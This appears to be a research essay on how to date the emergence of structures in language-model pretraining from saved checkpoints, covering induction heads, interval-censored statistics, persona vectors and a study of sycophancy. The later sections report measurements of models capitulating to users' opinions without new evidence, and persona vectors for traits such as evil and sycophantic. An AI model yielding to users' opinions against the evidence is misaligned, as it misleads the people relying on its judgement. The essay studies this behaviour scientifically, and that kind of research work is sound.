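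OLMo 1 is harder to explain. Howe found a copy advantage of 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens, and the model passed the 2-nat threshold only by 12 billion. The formula puts the onset at 1.27 billion, so the model reached the threshold six to ten times as late as the estimated onset. The definition matters here, because the rise had already begun at 0.71 nats. But the previous-token head, which induction builds on, also first passed its threshold at the 8-billion checkpoint. If the sample included the checkpoint at 4 billion, induction was not under way there either, and the estimate is too early by a factor of at least three. Levelling-off is not enough to explain this, since 800 steps of OLMo 1 are only 3.4 billion tokens.

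A more likely cause is the learning rate. Developers usually start training with a very low learning rate and raise it over a warm-up period. Aoyama and colleagues used a warm-up of 1% of training, so their models formed induction heads at close to the full rate. For OLMo 1, Ai2 raised the rate over 5,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens. The rate was at 6% of its peak at the estimated step 302, 40% at 8 billion tokens, and 60% at 12 billion.

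By a rough calculation, warm-up could account for the whole delay. Suppose that the onset depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, not the number of steps. With a linear warm-up over $W$ steps, the first $s$ steps add up to $s^2/2W$ steps at the full rate. Setting this equal to 302 with $W$ = 5,000 gives step 1,738, or 7.3 billion tokens, shortly before the checkpoint at which Howe saw a partial copy advantage. The assumption is crude, and one match is weak evidence for it, but the same calculation also changes the estimates for other models. *Olmo 3* reports a warm-up of 2,000 steps, which would move the estimated onset in its 7B model from 0.9 to 3.9 billion tokens, just before the first saved checkpoint.

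OLMo 2 7B would be an easy test of the warm-up correction, since it also had a warm-up of 2,000 steps and all the checkpoints needed are public. Without the correction, the formula puts the onset of induction at step 254, so induction should be plainly visible at step 600. With the correction, the onset moves to about step 1,000, so induction should be absent at step 600 and present by step 2,000. A levelling-off at large batches could also explain absence at step 600, but the formula's uncorrected estimate would still be too early for this model.

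Howe's own result for OLMo 2 can't settle this because the interval it covers is too wide to test any estimate. Induction was absent at 1 billion tokens (a copy advantage of −0.14 nats) and present at 21 billion. The paper also doesn't name the model size. Its limitations section describes the public models as 1B or smaller, which suggests OLMo 2 1B, and that model's first checkpoint after step 0 is at 21 billion tokens. But it has no known checkpoint near 1 billion. Even in the rerun, the first checkpoint after step 0 is at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens.

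The 7B model has checkpoints at both ends of the interval. In *Stage clarifications*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, Neelectric lists a revision named "step150-tokens1B", and step 5,000 comes at 21 billion tokens. The 7B model is therefore the more probable source, which would make the remark about model size wrong for this family. In that case, the true lower end of the interval is 0.63 billion tokens, because the label rounds up. The interval would also be wide only because of which checkpoints were sampled, since at least nine were released between steps 150 and 5,000. Without Howe's list of revisions, this remains an inference.

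For choosing a model, the formula's estimate is more useful as an early limit on when induction heads form than as a predicted date. If the first checkpoint comes well before the estimate, the checkpoints very probably start early enough to study induction heads. They may still start early enough if the first one comes after the estimate, especially where the warm-up was long. In OLMo 1, for example, induction passed the threshold well after the first checkpoint. Xu's still later date for the 1B model of July 2024 also supports this.

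### The previous-token head as an early sign

A precursor in the run itself can give a second estimate. In all the public models Howe measured, the previous-token head appeared before induction. The threshold for its score was 0.10. Pythia had already reached 0.37 at step 512, when induction was absent. OLMo 1 scored 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 scored 0.22 at the checkpoint labelled 1 billion.

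These checkpoints are too far apart to show how long the lead is, and each configuration has too few runs to show whether it is regular. Howe therefore trained small two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which each token influences the next and some stretches of text repeat. Thirty runs that differed only in their random seed passed the 2-nat threshold between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The formula based on batch and context size predicts the same time for all thirty, so it can't explain these differences.

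The runs passed the threshold for the previous-token head in almost the same order as they later acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, when the change was already happening.

The lead of 975 steps held for a wider model and for a different artificial language, but not when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate multiplied the lead by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. The ratio between the time of the early sign and the time of induction was more stable. Across 80 runs, the early sign appeared at a median of 0.843 of the time to induction, with half of the runs between 0.825 and 0.865, so induction follows at about 1.19 times the step of the early sign. Howe noticed this ratio only after the fact, but then set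 a range of 1.11 to 1.36 before testing five new runs with an untried learning rate, and all five fell within it.

If the ratio holds for Pythia, induction should form by step 696 (1.46 billion tokens) at the latest, because the previous-token head had passed its threshold by step 512. The released checkpoints alone only show that induction forms before 2.1 billion tokens. Nobody has validated the ratio on natural text or on models with more than two layers, so the earlier bound is a guess to test in a rerun.

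### False alarms

A precursor is useful as a warning only if it does not trigger in models that never acquire the capability. To test this, Howe trained 15 models that could not acquire induction. Ten were trained on the same artificial language without any repetition, so they had no examples to learn induction from. The other five had only one layer. None of the 15 produced a false alarm. In the ten trained without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061.

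This was a lenient test, because a previous-token head is useful in that language only for induction. Unless the text repeats, the current token is enough to predict the next one as well as possible. Howe then built a second language in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head improves predictions even when nothing repeats. In this language, the precursor gave a false alarm between steps 650 and 4,400 in all ten runs in which induction was blocked.

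Requiring both the previous-token head and a small early rise in the copy advantage at the same evaluation fixed the failure. None of the ten blocked runs raised an alarm under this combined rule. In the ten runs that could learn induction, the order of the alarms matched the order of the events exactly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early rise in copy advantage was also unreliable alone, raising temporary false alarms in two of those ten runs. Howe used the combined rule for the second-language runs among the 80 behind the 0.843 ratio.

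Natural text is more like the second language. In English, the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone, so previous-token heads are useful to a model even if it never forms induction heads. Finding such a head in an early public checkpoint therefore shows that one part of the induction circuit is in place, but not that induction is about to appear. A researcher who wants to use the head as an early sign of induction should also look for the first small copy advantage.

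### Other structures

No comparable formula exists for other structures. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work in which batch size also shifted when syntactic attention structure (heads that connect grammatically related words) emerged. They leave open whether their formula, or the independence from model size, also applies to this structure.

Only a handful of dates are available, most of them from Pythia. They include the early rise in correct word forms (before 100 million tokens) and the reorganisation of the readout (about 1.1 to 3.4 billion). Models learn which token tends to follow which before they form induction heads, according to work that Aoyama and colleagues cite. Attention sinks are harder to date. In Pythia 1B, Xu saw them reach a tenth of all heads at the checkpoint where induction appeared, at about 6 billion tokens, but warns that these may be two separate changes that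 more closely spaced checkpoints would distinguish. Tigges and colleagues cover circuits that perform specific tasks, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over the full 300 billion tokens.

If it isn't known when a structure forms, the easiest first step is to measure it at a few widely spaced Pythia checkpoints and compare when it appears there with the first saved checkpoint of the model under consideration. The comparison should allow a wide margin for differences between models. Induction took 4 to 12 times as many tokens to pass Howe's threshold in OLMo 1 as in Pythia, even though both models had the same context size and their batch sizes differed only by a factor of two.

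## Working out what a set of checkpoints can resolve

Before measuring anything, researchers can use the checkpoints' step numbers alone to work out how precisely they can date a change, which changes they can put in order, when they can call a change sudden, and how likely they are to miss a short stage.

### Dating a change

Let $t_1$ be the last checkpoint without the structure and $t_2$ the first checkpoint with it. The structure then formed in the interval $(t_1, t_2]$. Statisticians call such an event interval-censored. If the structure is already present at the first checkpoint, the event is left-censored, and the checkpoints give only the latest time it could have formed. If the structure is still absent at the last checkpoint, the event is right-censored, and the structure would have formed later or not at all.

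This reasoning assumes that a structure stays once it has formed. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, relied on that assumption to find when Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds each, first complete a given prompt correctly. They tested the middle one of each run's 154 checkpoints, then the middle one of the half that had to contain the change, and so on, which takes about eight tests. If a model gained the ability, lost it and gained it again, this search could find the second gain instead of the first. The team checked that its models did not revert in this way.

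Other studies count a capability as emerged only if it persists. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) dates a fact to the first checkpoint after which the model's preference for the right answer stays above a threshold. He et al. used probes to date when 35 categories of words become recognisable in the readout, and required each probe to pass its threshold at three checkpoints in a row. This protects against noisy readings, but a stage that shows up at only one or two checkpoints gets no date. The requirement is also demanding at Pythia's early spacing, because a category that passes at step 256 must still pass at step 1,000.

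The ratio $t_2/t_1$ is the relative uncertainty of a date. It is the same in steps and in tokens as long as the batch size is constant. For Pythia's released grid it comes to:

| Change lies between steps | Gap in steps | $t_2/t_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 256 | 2 |
| 512 and 1,000 | 488 | 1.95 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 and 11,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
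| 142,000 and 143,000 | 1,000 | 1.007 |

So a study using Pythia's checkpoints can date a change at the very end of training to within 0.7%, but a change before step 2,000 only to within a factor of about two. For a single estimate, the geometric mean $\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$ is the safest choice, because it is never off by more than a factor of $\sqrt{t_2/t_1}$. For a change between steps 512 and 1,000, it gives step 716, which is off by at most a factor of 1.4.

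A study that uses only some of the released checkpoints can have much wider gaps between them than the full release does. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used 27 of Pythia's checkpoints, including all the early ones, but after step 1,000 their next two are steps 3,000 and 13,000, so the ratios between consecutive checkpoints are 3 and 4.3. Measuring the nine released checkpoints between steps 3,000 and 13,000 would bring the ratio in that range down to 1.33 or less.

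### Putting two changes in order

A set of checkpoints can show which of two events happened first only if one of the checkpoints falls between them. If both events happen between consecutive checkpoints, every checkpoint shows either neither or both.

This affects many comparisons in early training. In Pythia 160M, He and colleagues dated 19 of their 35 word categories to step 256 and the other 16 to step 128, 512 or 1,000. The 35 categories form 595 pairs, and two categories dated to the same step cannot be ordered. The 19 at step 256 form 171 such pairs, and the other 16 form at least 35 more, however they are distributed over the other three steps. The order is therefore unknown for more than a third of the pairs.

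Checkpoint spacing also limits claims that two models change at the same time. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) tracks how strongly Pythia models separate categories of tokens, measured as a share of variance. This share multiplies between steps 32 and 64 at every model size with checkpoints at those steps, and the paper rightly describes the onset as the same across sizes only "to the resolution of the grid". One size could change at step 33 and another at step 64, after almost twice as many steps.

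Ties can also make a hypothesis look better supported than it is. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests whether models learn simple tasks before the tasks composed of them, for example putting a verb in its "-ing" form before doing that and capitalising the result. A case agrees with the hypothesis if the simple task emerges no later than the composite one, so ties count as agreement. The paper reports agreement in 54 of 76 cases. With checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart, some of these are probably ties, which are equally compatible with the opposite order. Fewer checkpoints would make the test easier to pass. With only the final checkpoint, all the tasks a model had learned would be tied, and every tie would count as agreement.

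The 22 exceptions are more informative than the agreements. In each exception, the model had passed the threshold on the composite task at some checkpoint but had not yet passed it on one of the components. Noise near the threshold could produce some of these cases, but wide spacing between checkpoints could not produce any of them.

When one event first shows up one checkpoint before another, its lead has no fixed length in steps. If the first event falls in $(t_0, t_1]$ and the second in $(t_1, t_2]$, the lead can be anything from almost nothing to almost $t_2 - t_0$. For events that first show up at Pythia's steps 4 and 8, the lead is less than 6 steps. For events that first show up at steps 100,000 and 101,000, it may be nearly 2,000. Longer leads vary too, since the eighth checkpoint before step 1,000 is step 4, while the eighth before step 100,000 is step 92,000.

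Howe reports that the previous-token head leads by one to eight checkpoints in the Pythia models. Because those checkpoints are unevenly spaced, this range can't confirm or contradict the median lead of 975 steps in Howe's small models.

### Telling a jump from a ramp

Suppose a score is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.9 at step 2,000. An instant jump at step 1,500 fits these readings, and so does a steady climb of 0.0008 per step. All that follows is that at some point the score rose at least as fast as its average over the gap:

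$$\text{steepest slope}\;\ge\;\frac{y_2-y_1}{t_2-t_1}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two readings. The bound holds because a slope can't be below its own average everywhere. The readings don't set an upper bound on the slope. In Howe's measurements of Pythia, the copy advantage rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats between steps 512 and 1,000, so it must have risen by at least 0.02 nats per step somewhere, but the whole rise could have taken only ten steps.

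The checkpoints put an upper bound on how long a change took. If the score is flat up to $t_1$ and flat again from $t_2$, the change took no longer than the gap between them. Baherwani and colleagues report that the probability of the right token stays very small and then jumps abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. After step 1,000, such a jump took at most 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens. This is under 1% of a Pythia run, but for a model that changes just before step 2,000, it could be half of its training so far.

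The team also copied attention patterns from the checkpoint after the change into the one before it, which restored most of the ability. This is good evidence that the ability depends on those patterns, but the patterns could have formed gradually between the two checkpoints.

How sudden a change looks also depends on the time axis. If a score climbs steadily from step 70,000 to step 140,000 of a Pythia run, the climb fills about half of a linear axis and looks gradual. A logarithmic axis from step 1 to step 143,000 covers about 17 doublings, and the climb takes up only one of them, so it looks like a late jump. The effect is reversed for early changes. A rise from step 2 to step 64 covers five doublings on the logarithmic axis but looks like a vertical line on the linear one.

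One safeguard is to plot the same readings against several measures of training progress. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) plotted an abrupt change in how a model handles syntax against training steps, the size of the weights, their distance from their initial values, and the length of the path they had travelled. The change was abrupt on all four axes, so larger optimizer steps alone don't explain it. However, changing the axis adds no readings between neighbouring checkpoints, so it can't show whether a change between them was a jump.

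### Missing a stage altogether

A transient stage can begin and end between two checkpoints. Let the stage last $d$ steps and the checkpoints lie $D$ steps apart, with $d$ smaller than $D$. A checkpoint catches the stage only if the stage begins during the last $d$ steps before it. If the start is random relative to the grid, this happens with probability $d/D$, so

$$P(\text{missed}) = 1-\frac{d}{D}$$

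In the linear part of Pythia's grid, a stage lasting 300 steps has a 70% chance of falling entirely between checkpoints, and one lasting 900 steps has a 10% chance. Any stage of 1,000 steps or more appears at one or more checkpoints. A single reading can be noise, though, and a stage must last at least 2,000 steps to be certain of appearing at two. Pythia's grid did capture the early stage, described in *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), in which models do worse than chance at choosing between two names.

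When each checkpoint is saved at twice the step of the previous one, the chance of missing a stage depends on the ratio of its last step to its first, rather than the difference between them. If that ratio is $r$, with $r$ below 2, and the stage's start is uniformly random on a logarithmic scale, the stage falls between checkpoints with probability $1-\log_2 r$. A stage from step 200 to step 260 has a ratio of 1.3, and stages with that ratio are missed 62% of the time, although this one includes the checkpoint at step 256.

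More seeds help if the stage starts at a different point in each run. With independent random starts, the chance that a 300-step stage falls between checkpoints in all ten runs of a Pythia model is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If the stage depends mainly on batch size or learning rate, it may start at nearly the same step in every run, and ten runs with the same checkpoint schedule can miss it as easily as one run.

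### Jumps that come from scoring

An apparent jump can come from the scoring as well as from wide spacing between checkpoints. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and the answer has $L$ tokens, it gets the whole answer right with a probability of roughly $p^L$. Suppose $p$ rises evenly from 0.5 at step 1,000 to 0.95 at step 10,000, and the answer has ten tokens. The share of fully correct answers is still below 3% at step 5,000 but reaches about 60% at step 10,000. The ability seems to appear late and fast, although $p$ rose by the same amount every thousand steps.

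In one large benchmark collection, over 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and picking the correct option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp rise became smooth. Their argument concerns models of different sizes, but the same mathematics applies to checkpoints of one model. They also list a separate cause of apparent jumps, having too few large models, which corresponds to wide gaps between checkpoints.

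The choice of score doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the correct option and the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Performance still began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous scores smooth some jumps but not all.

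To call a change sudden, a study needs both a continuous score and checkpoints close enough together to show a gradual rise if there was one. In the example with ten-token answers, saving a checkpoint at every step would leave the curve just as steep, because the steepness comes from the exponent. And a continuous score that is 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.9 at step 2,000 is consistent with either a jump or a gradual rise. Baherwani and colleagues date the ability by an all-or-nothing rule, whether the right token is the model's first choice, but they also plot the token's probability, which is continuous. This addresses much of the scoring objection to their claim of abruptness, but the gap of up to 1,000 steps between checkpoints remains.

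### Statistics for interval-censored dates

Medical statisticians have long had this problem, because when a tumour returns between two examinations, they don't know the exact date. Their methods use the whole interval, and *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (Korley, 2025) sets out the main ones. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the event has happened by time $t$. An interval-censored run contributes $F(t_2)-F(t_1)$ to the likelihood, a left-censored run contributes $F(t_2)$, and a right-censored run contributes $1-F(t_1)$, where $t_1$ is its last checkpoint.

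The Turnbull estimator finds the $F$ that makes the observed intervals most probable, without assuming any shape for it. Take an invented example of ten runs that differ only in their seed, two of which lack a usable checkpoint at step 2,000:

| Runs | Structure absent at step | Structure present at step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

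The two incomplete runs could belong to either of the last two gaps. The algorithm starts by treating all gaps as equally likely, so it counts each incomplete run as half a run in each of those two gaps, which gives shares of 30%, 50% and 20%. It then divides the incomplete runs again in the new proportion of 5 to 2, which gives 30%, 54% and 16%, and repeats this until the shares stop changing at 30%, 56% and 14%. The structure has therefore formed in an estimated 30% of runs by step 1,000 and 86% by step 2,000. If all ten runs had every checkpoint, counting the runs in each gap would give the shares directly.

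The median lies between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the Turnbull estimator can't narrow it further. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* explains that the estimate is defined only at the edges of the intervals. The method also assumes that examination times carry no information about the event. A checkpoint schedule fixed before training meets this assumption, but a schedule might not if the developer saved extra checkpoints whenever they noticed a change.

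Interval regression goes further by assuming a shape. The usual form is the accelerated failure time model,

$$\log T = \mu + \beta x + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where $T$ is the formation time, $x$ a property of the run such as its learning rate, and $\varepsilon$ random variation with a known distribution. Raising $x$ by one multiplies the formation time by $e^{\beta}$. This suits training well, since settings such as batch size tend to stretch or shrink formation times by a factor. With no $x$ and a log-normal distribution, the ten runs give a median of about step 1,250. A Weibull distribution, another common choice, gives about 1,350. The data can't decide between the two, so the extra precision comes from the assumption.

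The method also treats the observations as independent. That is reasonable for separate seeds but not for several structures in one run, because they share the same data and random variation in training.

No study of training dynamics appears to have applied these methods to dates read from checkpoints. The closest is *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), which handles right-censoring carefully. In Dong's small models, leaving out the runs that had not yet formed the circuit made the median formation time 15% to 19% too low. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) also uses survival statistics for right-censored training runs.

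For public checkpoints, however, Dong interpolates a single date within each gap. For example, Howe's induction scores for Pythia are 0.019 at step 512 and 0.93 at step 1,000. Linear interpolation puts the crossing of 0.5 at step 770, and logarithmic interpolation puts it at step 729. This agreement is misleading because both methods assume that the score rose evenly across the gap, and the true crossing could be at step 520 or step 990. Dong's predictions hold up under both kinds of interpolation and three thresholds, but these checks don't test the shared assumption.

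*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) instead fits an S-shaped curve through the readings from all checkpoints and uses it to estimate when the model learned each word. This works well when several readings fall on the slope, but if none do, the estimate again depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint of the gap as the time of the change. Korley warns that this can cause severe bias. *Semiparametric accelerated failure time models with time-varying covariates under partly interval censoring* reports an extreme case from simulations, in which the 95% confidence intervals for one coefficient contained the true value in 96.5% of trials when the analysis used the whole intervals, and in none when it used midpoints. The problem need not be as severe for checkpoints. After step 1,000, a midpoint in Pythia is wrong by at most 500 steps, which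 hardly matters when the runs being compared differ by tens of thousands of steps. An error of this kind matters more for early changes, and for runs whose changes fall in the same or neighbouring gaps.

None of these methods helps if every run's transition falls in the same gap, as happened with induction in the five Pythia suites that Howe measured. The Turnbull estimator assigns the gap a probability of 100%, and interval regression can't estimate the spread. The three model sizes could have formed induction heads at the same step or at steps that differ by a factor of almost 1.95, and only checkpoints inside the gap could show which.

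## When the first saved point comes too late

Xu could not tell when induction heads formed in OLMoE, because they were already present at the first checkpoint. In 2026 other teams had the same problem, known as left-censoring, when they studied character traits, yielding to a user's opinion, and learning from examples in the prompt. An earlier checkpoint would have helped in some of these cases, but in others the team's method would not have worked on a checkpoint that early.

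### Late checkpoints and late measurements

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four of them (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. They gave the model a description of a character named Alex, who either had the trait or had its opposite, and let it continue a phrase such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well it expressed the intended character. Only continuations that scored above 50 on both counted. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in one layer for the two kinds of continuation:

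$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$$

To test a vector, the team added a multiple of it to the activations while the model continued neutral prompts, and recorded how much the trait score rose.

The team sampled 17 Olmo 3 checkpoints, the first three at 4.2, 8.4 and 13 billion tokens. The third, at about 0.22% of pretraining, was the first to yield usable vectors. At the first two, the continuations were incoherent or didn't express the trait, so there was nothing to compute a vector from. As the paper acknowledges, a direction for the trait may exist before the model writes well enough to reveal it. More checkpoints from before 8.4 billion tokens would probably not help, because their output would fail the same filter.

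In Apertus, the persona vectors were already usable at the first released checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, so the checkpoints can't show when they formed. If they took as many tokens to form as in Olmo 3, the first checkpoint came at 16 times that number, but an onset at 5 billion or 200 billion tokens would fit the result equally well. The replication therefore confirms that Apertus has persona vectors early in its run, but not that they form at a similar time to those in Olmo 3.

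The paper gives the two results as 0.22% and 1.4% of pretraining. The second figure is just the position of Apertus's first checkpoint. Percentages also make an onset look earlier in a longer run. In Pythia, 13 billion tokens would be 4.3% of training, and six times the token count by which Howe found induction. The dates are upper bounds on emergence, not lower bounds as the paper describes them, because the vectors had formed by then.

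Sycophancy, the tendency to yield to a user who offers no new evidence, raises the same problem. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured it at 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages (training paths that lead to a released model). Each test begins with a short first-person story, for example about putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a nut allergy. The researchers supply the model's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable". A user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Deference is how far the second verdict moves towards the side the user takes. Capitulation is how much more often the model abandons its first verdict after an opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

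K2-Horizon 3.7B already deferred and capitulated at its first measured checkpoint, and neither tendency showed a sustained trend over 53 checkpoints. The model card of a larger sibling, MBZUAI-IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, gives the study of changing capabilities as the reason for releasing intermediate checkpoints. However, the 3.7B series starts too late to show when deference began. Because the token count of its first checkpoint is unconfirmed, the latest point in training at which deference could have begun is also unknown.

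The onset could be very early. Huang and Cai cite work on OLMo 2 in which the model begins to follow answers suggested in the prompt within the first few billion tokens of training. That behaviour is simpler than the one they study, but if K2-Horizon develops similarly, a first checkpoint at 10 billion tokens would come after the onset.

*Learning is Forgetting* tracks how much a model's internal representations reveal about the input and about the output to be predicted. In OLMo 2 7B, information about the output first increases, and then information about the input decreases, which the paper calls compression. The two smallest SmolLM2 models, with roughly 100 and 400 million parameters, showed little compression, and the paper suggests that "part of the issue may be" that their checkpoints start comparatively late.

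The guess that SmolLM2's late first checkpoint hides its compression is not very convincing. Compression is the second phase, so a late start should mainly hide the first, and would hide compression only if most of it were over by the first checkpoint. OLMo 2 1B also failed to compress much, though the paper chose the OLMo 2 family for its comprehensive checkpoints. Small size relative to the amount of training data is a likelier cause, especially as Pythia 1.4B, which saw far less data, did compress. A simple test would be to remove the early checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, up to the point where SmolLM2's begin, and see whether the 7B model's compression is still visible.

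### Telling early learning from an untrained network

A structure found at the first checkpoint may not come from training, because some measurements give the same result on any network of the same design, even one with random weights. Repeating the measurement at step 0, before any training, controls for this.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a result that would fail this control. Their prompts pair example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with a new sentence to label. To find out where the model stores the labels, they made a second version of each prompt with the two labels swapped. They then ran the original prompt, replacing the keys and values at its label tokens in every layer with those from the second version. (Other positions match against a token's key and read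 out its value.) In Qwen3-4B, this reproduced the full effect of swapping the labels, a shift of 7.18 nats towards the other label.

This result would occur in any transformer, so it doesn't show that the model reads its answer from the label tokens. The two prompts are identical except at the label tokens. In the first layer, every other position therefore has the same input in both versions and reads keys and values from the exchanged version, so its output matches that version. The same holds for every later layer, up to the answer. A reviewer pointed this out and confirmed it on randomly initialised networks. The informative result came from replacing only the values in layers 21 to 29, which produced 86% of the effect.

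Attention scores have a baseline too. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so position $i$ gives each available token about $1/i$. With 50 random tokens shown twice, the prefix-matching score is then

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100}\frac{1}{i}\approx 0.014$$

Howe's score of 0.019 for Pythia at step 512 is hardly above this, if the test sequences were of similar length.

Linear probes are especially easy to misread. The activations of a network with random weights still carry information about which words a text contains, and those words often indicate the property being tested for. For the same reason, an untrained network's average activations would differ somewhat between malicious and kind text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their vectors with random directions and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels. Both controls had almost no effect on the trait,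 while the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much. This shows that the effect is specific to the trait, but neither control uses an untrained model.

Researchers can often predict how a model would behave at step 0. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so it can't write coherent malicious text, with or without a persona vector. It also can't consistently give one of the example labels the highest probability across prompts. If a model does these things at its first saved checkpoint, it learned them earlier in training, but the checkpoints don't show when.

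A barely trained model might seem to defer only because it repeats the user's last verdict word. Huang and Cai guard against this by wording each opinion in two ways, for example "wrong" and "not acceptable". Repetition would push the model's second verdict toward "wrong" after the first wording and toward "acceptable" after the second, so averaging the two largely cancels its effect. They also test whether each checkpoint can tell clearly wrong acts from clearly acceptable ones. A checkpoint fails if it has less than an 80% chance of scoring a randomly chosen wrong act as more wrong than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Low deference at a checkpoint that fails may only mean that the model doesn't understand the stories.

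Where step 0 is not public, researchers can usually build an untrained network from the published configuration, using the developer's type of initialisation. Building several with different random seeds takes little compute and shows the range of scores that training has to exceed. But these substitutes can't show how a particular attention head started out, because before training, the third head in a layer shares only its place in the design with the third head in the same layer of another network.

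If the structure is absent at step 0, it formed during training, but this doesn't narrow down when. In Apertus, the onset could still be anywhere between 0 and 210 billion tokens, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower is infinite.

Sometimes neither control gives an answer. The persona method needs coherent text from the model, so it produces no vector for an untrained network. A possible control is to feed text written by a later checkpoint through the early and untrained networks and compare the resulting directions with the final one. Without a control like this, nobody can tell how much of the direction in Apertus at 210 billion tokens comes from vocabulary differences that would also show up in a random network. It is also unknown whether the direction formed before the model could write fluently or at the same time, and whether it formed gradually.

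### Abilities that form late

A late first checkpoint does no harm if the ability forms after it, as many abilities do. Gao and Gao tested OLMo 2 on two sets of thirty prompts, each prompt with four labelled examples. The examples used two labels twice each in one set and four labels once each in the other. On the four-label set, trained models often give no label, which Gao and Gao call the null action.

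The six checkpoints of the 1B model ranged from 21 billion to 4 trillion tokens. On prompts without repeated labels, the model still gave a label 63%, 73% and 60% of the time at the first three checkpoints, but only 13%, 3% and 17% of the time at the last three. Withholding labels therefore appeared between 315 and 839 billion tokens, long after the first checkpoint. Even checkpoints as far apart as Apertus's would have narrowed this down.

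Sycophancy is another example, and its rise in Olmo 3 7B and Apertus can be seen without early checkpoints. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 between the end of the first pretraining stage and step 2,000 of mid-training, a later stage with a different mixture of data that includes instructions. The model changed its verdict after an opposing opinion in about 91% of cases, up from 70%, and after a neutral remark in about 32%, down from 46%. Capitulation is the difference between these two rates, so roughly two-fifths of its rise comes from the drop in changes after neutral remarks. In Apertus, capitulation stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train the finished base model on example answers.

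The objection is correct for these cases, but an ability that forms late in one model can form early in another. At its first measured checkpoint, at 42 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B gave a label on only 17% of the prompts without repetition (five of thirty). That figure is rough, but it is far below the early 1B model's 60% to 73%. The 1B model still had not learned to withhold the label after more than seven times as many tokens. Anyone who chose checkpoints for the 7B model based on the 1B results would have started too late.

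Gao and Gao started sampling at step 10,000, which is too late, but Ai2 has released more than a dozen earlier checkpoints of the 7B model that would provide better data.

How researchers measure an ability also affects when it appears. Huang and Cai ran a version of their test in which the user states an opinion in the first message and the model has no earlier verdict to defend. In this version, Olmo 3's deference was already about 0.33 before mid-training and did not jump when the new data was introduced. So mid-training made the model more likely to give up a verdict under pressure, but the model followed users' opinions well before that.

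### Order and causes

Gao and Gao conclude that the parts of their circuit form in a fixed order: copying a repeated label, then withholding, then retrieval, which means choosing the label whose example belongs to the same class as the new sentence. Copying was already present at the first checkpoint of both models. In the 1B model at 21 billion tokens, it already depended on heads that detect repeated tokens. Disabling sixteen of these heads turned a preference of 0.11 nats for the right label into a preference of 1.96 nats against it.

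Neither model shows the full order in which copying, withholding and retrieval emerge. The 1B model has three checkpoints with copying but little withholding, so copying came first, but it never learned retrieval. The 7B model learned retrieval by 630 billion tokens, but it already had both copying and withholding at 42 billion, so either could have come first. The full sequence is inferred by combining the two models. It is plausible because holding back copying serves no purpose until a model can copy, but that order was not observed in the 7B model.

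Gao and Gao also tried six checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, which belongs to a family with many early checkpoints. Early checkpoints are only useful if the model eventually learns the task, and this model performed at chance on all six, so they could not use it to determine the order.

Causes are even harder to establish when a change begins before the first saved checkpoint. K2-Horizon may defer from its first checkpoint because of something in its training data, or because language models in general learn to follow suggestions early. A checkpoint from before the change could at least show which data the model had seen by then. Instruction-style data are an obvious candidate given the jump in Olmo 3, but Apertus had such data in its pretraining mixture and capitulated little until fine-tuning. Even checkpoints on both sides of a change aren't enough to identify its cause, because, as Huang and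 Cai note, data, objectives and the length of training change together. They can therefore locate a change but not isolate what produced it.

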